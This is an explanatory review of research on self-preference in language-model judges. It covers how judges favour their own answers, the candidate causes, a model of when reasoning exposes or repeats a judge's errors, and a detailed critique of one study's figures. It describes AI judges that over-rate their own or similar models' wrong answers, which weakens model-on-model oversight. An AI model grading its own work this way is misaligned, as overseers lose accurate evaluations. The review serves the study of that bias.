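# Self-preference in language-model judges that reason before giving a verdict

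## Judges that reason first, and what counts as favouring oneself

Self-preference is a language model's tendency to favour its own answers when grading. Developers use language models for much of the grading that once required people. The model, called a judge, reads a question and one or two answers, then outputs a score or names the better answer. A judge often grades its own answers, because its developer wants to rank it against rival models or because it supplies the feedback for its own further training.

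Panickssery, Bowman and Feng argued in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that a judge's favouritism towards its own outputs inflates benchmark scores for itself and for models like it, can grow when a model trains on its own feedback, and weakens oversight where one model checks another. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, *UDA* (2025) reports self-bias ranging from −38% to +90%, measured against other judges' scores. Newer judges often reason at length before giving a verdict, and studies disagree on whether this reduces the favouritism.

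### How a model judge works

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the two formats that most later studies use. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question with two answers, labelled A and B, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it receives one answer and gives it a score, for instance from 1 to 10. Pairwise comparison requires many more judgements as models are added, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single-answer grading requires fewer, but its scores can fail to reflect small differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes.

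The pairwise prompt in that paper instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, compare the answers in a short explanation, and finish with A, B or, for a tie, C. These fixed labels let a script extract the verdict. With this method, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human experts in 85% of non-tied votes, compared with 81% agreement among the experts themselves.

Some studies measure the probability a judge assigns to each label, not just the label it outputs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate, so a researcher can read off the probabilities of A and B. These distinguish a judge that puts 0.55 on its own answer from one that puts 0.99 on it, even though both output the same letter.

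The order in which a judge sees two answers can strongly affect its verdict. Zheng and colleagues generated two answers to each question with the same model, GPT-3.5, and had judges compare them twice with the order swapped. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, did so in only 24%, and in most of the other cases it favoured whichever answer came first. This was a hard test because the answers were nearly identical, and the models date from 2023. Still, a judge that tends to pick the first answer would seem to prefer itself whenever its own answer came first. Studies therefore show each pair in both orders and combine the results. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins twice. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, let a clear verdict in one order outweigh a tie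 in the other, and they record a tie when two clear verdicts contradict each other. Other studies average the probabilities from the two orders.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) gives an example in which two models judged a pair of answers that they had written themselves. A user had asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that, as a language model, it could not see the objects around the user, and then listed ten things. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker OpenAI model, listed ten things without any explanation. The human rater preferred the plain list, while each model preferred its own answer. Both answers are good, and this one pair cannot show whether GPT-4 favoured its own writing or gives more weight to caveats than the rater did.

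### Three kinds of judge

A direct-answer judge outputs its verdict immediately. Chen and colleagues enforced this by limiting the model to one token and taking the verdict label with the highest score. Panickssery and colleagues told their judges to reply with only "1" or "2".

Prompted chain of thought leaves the model unchanged and instructs it to write out its reasoning step by step before giving a verdict. What the reasoning contains depends on the prompt. Chen and colleagues let the judge reason freely. For mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues asked it to solve the problem itself before comparing the answers, and one of the judges in *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for testing judges, also starts by writing its own reference answer. Asking for a short explanation before the verdict is a mild form of prompted chain of thought. Wataoka and colleagues used such a prompt, so GPT-4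 wrote a few sentences of comparison before each verdict, and it still favoured itself.

A reasoning model is trained to produce a long reasoning trace by default before it answers. Chen and colleagues used five "distilled" reasoning models. These were versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model.

Results are hard to interpret when prompted chain of thought and reasoning models are grouped together. Adding a chain-of-thought prompt leaves the model the same, so any change in the verdicts comes from the new instructions and the text they elicit. When a study moves to a reasoning model, the judge is a different model that has had further training and gets different questions wrong. Since self-preference concerns the judge's own answers, the answers under comparison change as well. The distilled models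 judged answers they had written themselves, not those of the ordinary Llama and Qwen models tested alongside them. The sampling also differed, with some randomness for the reasoning models and none for the rest. A lower rate of self-preference in a reasoning model might therefore come from the trace, the extra training, or a different set of wrong answers, and only an effect of the trace would show that reasoning helps.

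### Deserved and harmful self-preference

Panickssery and colleagues use "self" in "self-preference" to mean only that the judge is the same underlying model that wrote one of the answers. They leave open whether the model has any representation of itself.

A strong model should often pick its own answers, because they are often better. When a judge picks its own answer, the self-preference is deserved if that answer is better, which Chen and colleagues call "legitimate", and harmful if the other answer is better.

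Suppose a judge compares 100 of its answers with those of a rival. Its own answer is better in 75 of the pairs, and it picks its own answer 80 times. The obvious measure of bias is the surplus, 80 minus 75, and five points look like a minor flaw. Two very different judges fit these figures:

| | Discerning judge | Indifferent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Picks itself when its answer is better (75 pairs) | 75 | 60 |
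| Picks itself when the rival's answer is better (25 pairs) | 5 | 20 |
| Picks itself in total | 80 | 80 |
| Surplus | 5 points | 5 points |
| Rate of harmful self-preference | 20% | 80% |

The indifferent judge picks its own answer four times out of five whichever answer is better, so its verdicts carry no information about quality. The surplus doesn't show this because two kinds of error offset each other. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) expresses the surplus as unearned credit minus unrecognized merit, which here gives 5 − 0 for the discerning judge and 20 − 15 for the indifferent one. A surplus of five points in this example is compatible with any harmful rate from 20% to 100%. The more careful studies therefore report separately how often the judge picks its own answer when the rival's is better.

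Real data show the same pattern. In the 2,238 pairs from which Wataoka and colleagues calculated GPT-4's bias, humans preferred GPT-4's answer about 88% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred its own only slightly more often, about 90% of the time. But when the humans chose GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them in 94.5% of cases. When they chose the rival's, it agreed in only 42.5% and picked its own answer in the other 57.5%. Some of these disagreements are probably due to noise in the human votes. When one side wins nearly nine times in ten, careless or idiosyncratic votes make up an unusually large share of the few votes against it, and a judge that disagrees with those votes may well be right.

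All of this requires knowing which answer is better. Researchers can check answers in mathematics or code, but for open-ended requests they need human raters or a gold panel, a group of outside models whose majority verdict stands in for true quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as its panel. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used simulated scores to illustrate that, without such a reference, the same amount of bias nearly disappears when the judge's own answers are worse than the others and looks far too large when they are better. They then had human annotators rate 5,364 answers from nine models and estimated how many extra points each model, as a judge, gave its own answers over other models' answers with the same human ratings. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet over-rated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B,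 a small model, under-rated its own.

Even when the better answer is known, a judge that picks its own worse answer may not be favouring itself. If it cannot solve the problem, it may pick wrong answers regardless of who wrote them. Roytburg and colleagues therefore count only excess self-preference, which is how much more often a judge favours its own worse answer than an equally bad one by another model.

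### Early findings and two proposed causes

Zheng and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023 as "self-enhancement bias", a term they took from social psychology. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both models also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to say whether the bias existed.

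The following year, Panickssery and colleagues proposed that models favour their own text because they recognize it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles and asked each model, in separate prompts, which of two summaries was better and which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) on 500 examples brought the other two models above 90%, and across the fine-tuned versions self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition. They called this "initial evidence", and they had not controlled for the true quality of the summaries. However, they argued indirectly that some of the preference was undeserved. When two models judged the same pairs, their preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so on some pairs both models favoured their own summary, though at most one of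 the two could be better.

Wataoka and colleagues offered a simpler explanation: judges favour text that is familiar to them. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a given model, and a model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model. Most of the judges they could test favoured low-perplexity answers more than humans did, and to a similar degree whether or not the judges had written them. If this explanation is right, a judge could favour its own answers without recognising them. They could not test this on GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias in the study, because OpenAI did not expose the probabilities needed to compute perplexity.

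Later work has weakened both explanations but ruled out neither. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether models could identify which of ten systems had written a text, and they did little better than chance. That is harder than choosing between two texts, and *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), which used pairs, found a correlation of 0.63 between recognition and self-preference in the harmful cases. It remains unclear which causes which. According to *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026), models tend to claim authorship of text that they perceive as better, so they may judge quality first and claim authorship as a result.

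To test whether familiarity explains self-preference, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own outputs with others of similar perplexity. Among the most familiar quarter of outputs, the self-preference ratio (1 means none) was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark, but only 1.03 on a medical one. Familiarity could therefore account for most of the effect on the medical benchmark, but clearly not on the coding one. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no substantial role for familiarity, but found that labelling a text as the judge's own or as another's can sway the verdict. Judges see no such label in most evaluations, so this finding does not show that attributed authorship usually affects their verdicts.

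Not every judge favours itself. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a test of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. In the medical evaluation of *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), however, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even when the answers were shown without their authors' names.

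Because the cause of the bias is unsettled, reasoning could plausibly either correct it or rationalize it. Chen and colleagues expected reasoning to correct it, because a model may need more analysis than a one-token verdict allows to find its own mistake and override its first reading. But the same model writes the reasoning trace, with the same blind spots and stylistic preferences, so the trace may only justify the verdict the model would have given anyway.

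## How solving the question again can expose or repeat the judge's own mistake

When a question has one correct answer, a deliberating judge can solve it again and compare the result with its earlier answer and the rival's. If the judge avoids its earlier mistake, it will see that the rival was right, but if it repeats the mistake, its own wrong answer will look confirmed. A simple model with three probabilities describes when this reasoning should reduce harmful self-preference and when it should increase it.

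### The chance of picking one's own wrong answer

Suppose the judge's earlier answer was wrong and the rival's was right. With probability *c*, the fresh attempt is correct. It then matches the rival's answer, and the judge picks the rival. With probability *r*, the fresh attempt repeats the earlier error, so it matches the judge's own answer and the judge picks itself. Otherwise the attempt gives some other wrong result that matches neither answer, and the judge must decide on other grounds, such as style or how plausible the working looks. Call the chance that it then picks its own answer *s*. This gives

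harmful self-preference = *r* + *s*(1 − *c* − *r*)

The table applies the formula to two invented cases. In the first, the judge made a mistake in a long calculation and may well avoid it next time. In the second, it misremembers a fact and will probably repeat the error.

| Illustration | Slip in a calculation | Wrongly remembered fact |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempt is correct (*c*) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
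| Fresh attempt repeats the error (*r*) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Fresh attempt matches neither answer | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Judge picks itself when neither matches (*s*) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harmful self-preference | 0.40 | 0.75 |

For both cases, the baseline is a direct-answer judge that picks its own wrong answer 60% of the time, also an invented figure. Reasoning lowers that rate to 40% for the slip and raises it to 75% for the remembered fact. When *s* is 0.5, the formula reduces to 0.5 + (*r* − *c*)/2, so reasoning lowers the rate whenever *r* − *c* is below 0.2. The value of *s* matters less here, since raising it to 0.8 changes the two results only to 46% and 78%.

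*c* is easy to overestimate because it is the judge's accuracy on questions it has already got wrong once. If a model always solves 75 out of 100 questions and solves each of the other 25 one time in five, its overall accuracy is 80%. But all its mistakes come from those 25 questions, so *c* is only 0.2.

If this account is right, reasoning should help most where a second attempt is likely to come out differently, as in multi-step calculation, and least where the judge holds a fixed false belief. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning reduced harmful self-preference by a larger proportion on mathematics and code than on factual questions.

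### How often a second attempt repeats the first error

An older technique, self-consistency, samples several answers from a model and keeps the most common one. It works best when correct answers match and wrong ones differ from each other. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) found that agreement among samples was closely correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. If wrong answers always differed, *r* would be small and solving the question again would nearly always help.

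On factual questions, models repeat many of their errors when they answer again. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took wrong answers from Qwen and Llama models of different sizes and sampled 15 more answers to each question. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples repeated it. On science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so a greater share of their errors were self-consistent. When a judge re-solves a question on which its error is self-consistent, *r* and harmful self-preference are both close to 1.

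A direct-answer judge would probably also do worse on such questions. Tan and colleagues asked four models whether their own answers were true, and measured how well the probability of "True" separated correct answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.85 when the wrong answers varied and from 0.53 to 0.75 when they were self-consistent. Holding the direct-answer judge at 60% in both illustrations is therefore unrealistic. Its rate is likely to be higher where *r* is high, so reasoning may do less damage by comparison than the 75% suggests.

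Reasoning can also change *r* itself. To see how, it helps to rewrite the formula using *q*, the share of wrong fresh attempts that repeat the earlier error, which equals *r*/(1 − *c*):

harmful self-preference = (1 − *c*) × (*q* + *s*(1 − *q*))

The first factor is how often the fresh attempt is wrong. The second is how often the judge picks itself when that happens.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured a close equivalent of *q* in Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Both modes use the same weights, so differences in training cannot explain the results. Two sizes of the model answered each question eight times in each mode, and Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. For example, if six attempts are wrong, and four give 12 while two give 15, that chance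 is 14/30, or 0.47.

The chance that two of a model's wrong answers to the same question would match was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500, which contains mathematics problems, and from 0.60 to 0.75 on MMLU-Pro, which contains exam questions with ten options each. The figures are higher on MMLU-Pro partly because each question has only nine wrong options, but if the model chose among those at random, two wrong answers would match only 11% of the time. Reasoning also removes some questions from the comparison, because the model no longer gets them wrong. When Althoubi kept only questions on which the model had made at least two errors both with and without reasoning, the chance was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

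A higher *q* is bad for a judge that re-solves the question, but reasoning also makes wrong attempts rarer. With *s* at 0.5, the increases in *q* on MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro would each raise harmful self-preference by about 9% if *c* stayed the same. Cutting the number of wrong attempts by 8 or 9% would offset this. On average across the ten comparisons, the share of questions on which the model got fewer than half its attempts right fell from 37% to 14%, a far larger improvement.

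That improvement is for all questions, but *c* concerns only those the judge has already failed. If the judge also reasoned when it wrote its earlier answer, the questions it failed are mostly the ones on which reasoning doesn't help. On MATH-500, the smaller model made two or more errors on 117 problems without reasoning and on only 25 with it. I expect the model to be unusually likely to fail those 25 again, though Althoubi did not test judges.

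### Whether judges follow their own solution

The formula assumes that the judge treats its new solution as correct and picks whichever answer agrees with it. Experiments that control which solution the judge is given provide the best test of this assumption.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 difficult business and finance questions with worked answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Experts marked six models' answers to all 200 questions. Five of those models then judged pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, and had to pick the correct one. The judges reasoned before each verdict and were given either no reference answer, their own answer to the question as a reference, or one written by a human.

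The results are given as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the experts and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On questions that GPT-4o had itself answered correctly, its kappa was 0.78 without a reference and 0.86 with its own answer. On questions that the judges had answered wrongly, agreement was much lower:

| Judge, on questions it had failed | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
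|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The human reference restored most of the agreement, so the judges could compare answers and mainly lacked a correct solution to compare them with. Four of the five judges did somewhat worse with their own answer as the reference than with no reference. This fits the account, since a judge without a reference may get the question right the second time, and seeing its own wrong answer makes that less likely. However, the differences between these two conditions are small relative to their margins of error (about ±0.09 for GPT-4o), so the evidence for this step is weaker than the evidence for the effect of a correct reference.

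Many of these pairs contain no answer by the judge, so kappa here measures accuracy, not self-preference. To measure self-preference, Krumdick and colleagues had the judges mark single answers as correct or incorrect. On average, judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. The gap was especially large when judges had no reference answer or only their own, and it narrowed when they had a human reference.

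Judges also follow incorrect solutions written by others. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average kappa fell from 0.46 with no reference to 0.21 when the researchers supplied references that people had edited to be incorrect. A reference taken from an unrelated question did not cause a comparable drop. The judges did not always follow the incorrect references. Most of the exceptions were reasoning errors, such as claiming that an answer agreed with the reference when it didn't, but in some cases the judge identified the reference as wrong and overruled it.

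A false belief can also override a reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions and found that judges tended to follow their own beliefs when the new reference contradicted them. The problem almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's belief, so the judges had understood the instructions. This seems at odds with how well the human references worked for the finance questions. Those references may have worked better because they included the full working, which a judge can check line by line. A factual question has no working to check, so the judge can only compare the reference with what it remembers.

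Without a reference, judges may rely on their own solution much less than the formula assumes. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested 11 models that used prompted chain of thought both to answer questions and to judge other models' answers. They measured the correlation between whether a judge answered a question correctly and whether it correctly judged another model's answer to that question, controlling for whether the judged answer was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 model-dataset combinations and never above 0.5. When the prompt included the judge's own earlier answer as a reference, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 combinations.

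The correlation may be weak because the judges solved the questions again and reached different results from before, which is how reasoning is supposed to help, or because they were swayed by the answer they were judging. The answers clearly swayed them to some extent, because on MMLU-Pro every judge overestimated the share of correct answers, by between 11 and 22 percentage points. A judge that accepts a wrong answer because it reads well has not relied on its own solution, even if it wrote one out.

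Tying the judge to its own answer is also risky. On MMLU-Pro, Lin and colleagues found that this method improved judging only for models that could correctly answer more than about half of the questions themselves, a threshold they expect to vary between datasets. Weaker models produced too many wrong reference answers, and a judge with a wrong reference can reject a correct answer because the two don't match. In the formula, this method pushes *r* towards 1 on every question the judge got wrong.

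### Favouring other models that make the same mistakes

In this account, the judge picks the answer that agrees with its new solution. Its own earlier answer often agrees because the same model produced both. The judge doesn't need to recognise its own writing, and it would treat another model's answer the same way if that answer contained the same error.

To extend the formula, let *m* be the chance that the judge's fresh attempt gives the same wrong answer as some other model. The chance that the judge favours that model's wrong answer over a correct one is *m* + *s*(1 − *c* − *m*). Subtracting this from the judge's rate for its own wrong answers gives

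excess self-preference = (*r* − *m*)(1 − *s*)

if *s* is the same for both. In the calculation example, *r* was 0.3. If *m* is 0.1, the judge favours its own wrong answer 40% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time, an excess of ten points with no recognition of authorship. If both models gave the same wrong answer, *m* would equal *r* and the excess would vanish, which makes identical wrong answers a useful control. Recognition or familiarity could still add to the bias by making *s* higher for the judge's own answers.

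Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, provide evidence that shared errors matter. They had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to MMLU-Pro questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Separately, they compared how the judges and the models answered the same questions as multiple choice. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the researchers corrected for this:

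similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is the level of agreement that two models of the same accuracy would reach if their mistakes were independent. Two models that choose different wrong options are counted as disagreeing, so they score highly only if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). The re-solving account predicts this result, but the result doesn't prove that the judges were matching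 answers to their own solutions, because models that make similar mistakes may also write in similar ways, especially within one family.

A judge from a different family may avoid much of the problem. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error on a question, Llama3.1-70B repeated it just as consistently only 9.6% of the time, according to Tan and colleagues. This is a strict measure of overlap, and it comes from one pair of models on factual questions. However, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which would bring *m* closer to *r* and make an outside judge less independent.

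### Where the account may not apply

An open-ended request, such as one for a travel article or advice, has no single correct answer for the judge to reach by trying the task itself. The judge could still draft its own response and prefer whichever answer resembles it, but there would be no error for the draft to expose. *c* then has no clear meaning, and the account gives no reason to expect reasoning to help. *Beyond the Surface* compared two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a distilled Qwen model, with an ordinary Qwen model of the same size on such tasks, and found that the reasoning models did not necessarily show less self-preference.

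Even when a question has a correct answer, estimates of *c* and *r* from independent attempts may be too high or too low for a judge. The studies of repeated errors had models answer without seeing any candidates, but a judge reads both candidates before it starts to reason. The rival's working could lead the judge to the correct method and raise *c*, but the judge's own earlier working could just as easily lead it back to the old mistake and raise *r*. A judge may also fill its trace with remarks on the clarity and completeness of the two answers and choose on that basis, without solving the question again. In that case, neither *c* nor *r* affects the verdict.

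## Tasks with a checkable answer

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether reasoning reduces harmful self-preference, using questions with known correct answers. Ordinary models compared their own answers with those of other models, once without reasoning and once with prompted chain of thought. Reasoning models then did the same with their own answers. Harmful self-preference was lower with prompted chain of thought than without reasoning, and lower still in reasoning models, for every group of models and on every task. The first drop is good evidence that prompted reasoning makes a judge pick its own wrong answers less often. The further drop in reasoning models is much harder to interpret, because both the judge and the answers it was judging had changed.

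### The questions, the rivals and the measure

The questions came from three sets. MATH-500 contains 500 mathematics problems. MMLU is a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and the researchers drew 1,000 of them at random. MBPP+ contains short Python programming tasks, and an answer counts as correct only if the code passes a set of tests.

Eleven ordinary models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, served as direct-answer judges. Every judge was compared with the same seven rivals, which ranged from the very small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. Earlier studies often used a different set of rivals for each judge, so a difference between two judges could be due to their rivals.

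For mathematics and MMLU, the prompt asked the judge to assess the "quality" of the two answers and did not mention correctness. For code, it asked which function was more accurate. The judge could choose A, B or a tie, and it saw each pair in both orders.

The measure of harmful self-preference is

harmful self-preference = (1/7) × Σ (*h*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ)

where the sum runs over the seven rivals. *n*ᵢ is the number of questions that the judge had answered wrongly and rival *i* correctly. *h*ᵢ is the number of those questions on which the judge, after both orders, still preferred its own answer. Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, play no part.

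As a direct-answer judge on MATH-500, Qwen2.5-32B picked its own wrong answer every time against Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5. It did so 80% of the time against GPT-3.5, 75% against Gemma-2-2B, 71.4% against Llama-3.2-1B, 37.5% against Mistral-Small and 33.3% against GPT-4o. The mean of the seven rates is 71.0%, with each rival weighted equally whether it contributes three questions or ninety.

### Three ways of reaching a verdict

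The direct-answer judges gave a one-token verdict: A, B or T (for a tie).

For prompted chain of thought, the same models judged the same answers again. The new prompt told the judge to end with a sentence stating the verdict, but did not tell it to solve the question or check the working.

The reasoning models were the five distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose Llama and Qwen backbones matched those of five ordinary judges. They received the same instructions as the judges prompted to use chain of thought, followed by a marker that opens the reasoning trace. Before the judging, the researchers removed the traces from these models' own answers, leaving only the final part, which usually still contained a short explanation. The traces would have made these answers far longer than their rivals', and length alone can sway a judge.

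The table gives the average harmful self-preference in percent and, in brackets, the average number of tokens the judge wrote. Direct-answer judges wrote no reasoning.

| Task | Models | Direct answer | Prompted chain of thought | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Llama 8B | 29.5 | 22.8 (175) | 15.3 (1,473) |
| | Llama 70B | 34.3 | 21.2 (237) | 17.6 (839) |
| | Qwen 7B | 56.9 | 19.3 (97) | 17.0 (839) |
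| | Qwen 14B | 59.5 | 27.0 (148) | 24.0 (958) |
| | Qwen 32B | 71.0 | 56.2 (126) | 34.6 (796) |
| MMLU | Llama 8B | 48.1 | 41.2 (177) | 40.2 (510) |
| | Llama 70B | 73.4 | 68.5 (296) | 61.9 (410) |
| | Qwen 7B | 63.6 | 40.4 (108) | 33.1 (470) |
| | Qwen 14B | 68.4 | 63.3 (137) | 53.1 (509) |
| | Qwen 32B | 76.0 | 57.1 (130) | 55.9 (496) |
| MBPP+ | Llama 8B | 65.4 | 21.1 (379) | 12.9 (1,328) |
| | Llama 70B | 44.1 | 34.8 (239) | 8.6 (1,222) |
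| | Qwen 7B | 47.7 | 32.7 (103) | 15.7 (1,321) |
| | Qwen 14B | 53.6 | 41.5 (162) | 12.9 (1,352) |
| | Qwen 32B | 50.2 | 30.1 (520) | 5.4 (1,516) |

Averaged over the five groups, prompted chain of thought cut the rate by 42% on MATH-500, 39% on MBPP+ and 18% on MMLU. The reasoning models' rates were 57%, 79% and 26% lower, respectively, than those of the direct-answer judges. The reductions may be smallest on MMLU because a judge that misremembers a fact will often misremember it again. Even with a reasoning trace, three of the five judges picked their own wrong answer more than half the time on MMLU.

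Within a task, judges that wrote more did not reliably improve more, so the amount of reasoning may not explain the difference between tasks, even though the reasoning models also wrote much less on MMLU than on the other two. On MATH-500, Qwen 7B improved the most with prompted chain of thought, from 56.9% to 19.3%, but wrote the least, an average of 97 tokens. That is too short to solve many of these problems from the beginning. The judge may have found a mistake in the working it was shown, or noticed that the two final answers differed and checked only the step where the solutions diverged. It may also simply have declared more ties.

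### Stronger models and their own mistakes

Among the eleven direct-answer judges, the models that answered more questions correctly also tended to judge more accurately. The correlation between the two kinds of accuracy was 0.80 on MATH-500, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on MBPP+. Qwen2.5-72B was the most accurate judge on MATH-500. When exactly one of the two answers was correct, it picked that answer 92% of the time.

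When the wrong answer was its own, Qwen2.5-72B picked it 86.2% of the time on MATH-500, the highest rate of any judge on that task, 73.5% of the time on MMLU and 62.7% on MBPP+. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models generally had higher rates, clearly so on MATH-500 and MMLU and less clearly on MBPP+. The pattern also depends on the model family. On MATH-500, the rate rose from 57.5% for the smallest Qwen model to 86.2% for the largest, while the four Llama models stayed between 29.5% and 39.4% in no clear order of size. The Llama models did show the trend on MMLU, where their rate rose from 30.1% to 73.4%.

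A stronger judge can still do less harm, because it has fewer wrong answers to favour. Suppose a weak judge answers 100 questions, and on 40 of them its answer is wrong and its rival's is right. If it picks its own answer on 40% of those, it gives 16 harmful verdicts. A strong judge that has only 5 such questions and picks its own answer on 86% of them gives about 4. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a judge that performs well on the task, and having it reason before its verdict to reduce the bias on the questions it still gets wrong.

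They interpret the higher rate as overconfidence. But the questions that a strong model gets wrong are mostly hard ones, on which it might pick a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. When Roytburg and colleagues controlled for this, most of the measured bias disappeared.

The choice of rival also matters. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-32B as a direct-answer judge picked its own wrong answer 98.0% of the time against Llama-3.2-1B, but only 27.2% against GPT-4o. A very small model sometimes guesses the right option or explains it poorly, so a judge that prefers the better-argued answer will choose its own. That choice would be right in most cases where the two models disagree, but the measure includes only the cases where it is wrong.

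Chen and colleagues also conclude that most self-preference in strong models is deserved. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer on MATH-500 and only one of the two answers was correct, its own was correct 97% of the time. This figure needs some caution because the published tables are not fully consistent. According to the harmful rates, Qwen2.5-14B always picked itself when it was wrong and Gemma-2-2B was right. According to the table of deserved preferences, it was right every time it picked itself over Gemma-2-2B. Both cannot be true of the same verdicts, and the paper does not explain the difference. The comparison of the three conditions uses only the harmful rates, so this conflict does not directly undermine it.

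### How many errors lie behind the averages

Chen and colleagues do not report how many questions each rate is based on, but the percentages limit what that number could be. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-32B's rate against Gemma-2-2B was 75% without reasoning and 50% with prompted chain of thought. Both conditions used the same answers, so the number of questions must be a multiple of four. Against Phi-3.5, the rates of 100% and 50% could come from as few as two questions.

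The smallest question counts that fit all seven rivals add up to 36. With those counts, the fall from 71.0% to 56.2% is a net change of only five verdicts. The true counts could be two or three times larger. But if Phi-3.5 contributed only two questions, one changed verdict produced about half of the fall, because each rival has a seventh of the weight.

The same problem affects the 86% for Qwen2.5-72B. Its rate was 100% against five of the seven rivals, which is easy to reach when a strong model has lost to a weak one only a few times. Against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, the rates were 53.3% and 50.0%. These stronger rivals probably contributed most of the questions, so the pooled rate over all questions is likely well below 86%.

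The evidence is firmer on MMLU. For Qwen2.5-32B, the percentages there imply at least 15 questions for every rival and at least 92 for GPT-4o, and prompted chain of thought lowered the rate against all seven. Small counts also matter less because most of the results point the same way. Five models, three tasks and seven rivals give 105 comparisons between a direct-answer judge and the same model with prompted chain of thought. The rate fell in 90, rose in 8 and stayed the same in 7. These comparisons are not independent, because a judge's mistake on one question can affect the rate against several rivals, but a few odd verdicts could not produce such a consistent pattern.

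### Ties and contradictory verdicts

A judge's rate of harmful self-preference can fall without the judge picking the correct answer more often, because a tie doesn't count as favouring itself. The judge can declare a tie, or it can pick a different answer when the order changes, which Chen and colleagues also record as a tie. A judge that always picked the first answer would have a harmful rate of zero and would never identify the correct answer.

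Suppose a judge gave wrong answers to 100 questions that its rival got right. When it gives a verdict directly, it picks its own answer on 60, picks the rival's on 30 and declares a tie on 10. When it reasons first, it picks its own answer on 40, picks the rival's on 30 and declares a tie on 30. Its harmful rate has fallen by a third, but it is no better at recognising the right answer. The change may still be an improvement, since a tie distorts a ranking less than a win for the wrong answer.

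Reasoning might make a judge less likely to choose its own answer, whether or not that answer is better. Its rate of harmful self-preference would then fall, but so would its deserved self-preference. Ruling this out would require knowing how often the judges picked the correct answer in each condition, and Chen and colleagues report that accuracy only for the direct-answer judges. They also don't report how often the judges that reasoned first picked their own answers when those were correct. Their claim that reasoning leads to more accurate verdicts is plausible, but the published rates do not establish it.

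Ties could also explain part of the link between ability and harmful self-preference. If weaker judges change their verdicts more often when the answers switch order, more of their verdicts become ties, and their rates of harmful self-preference look low for a reason unrelated to how much they favor their own answers.

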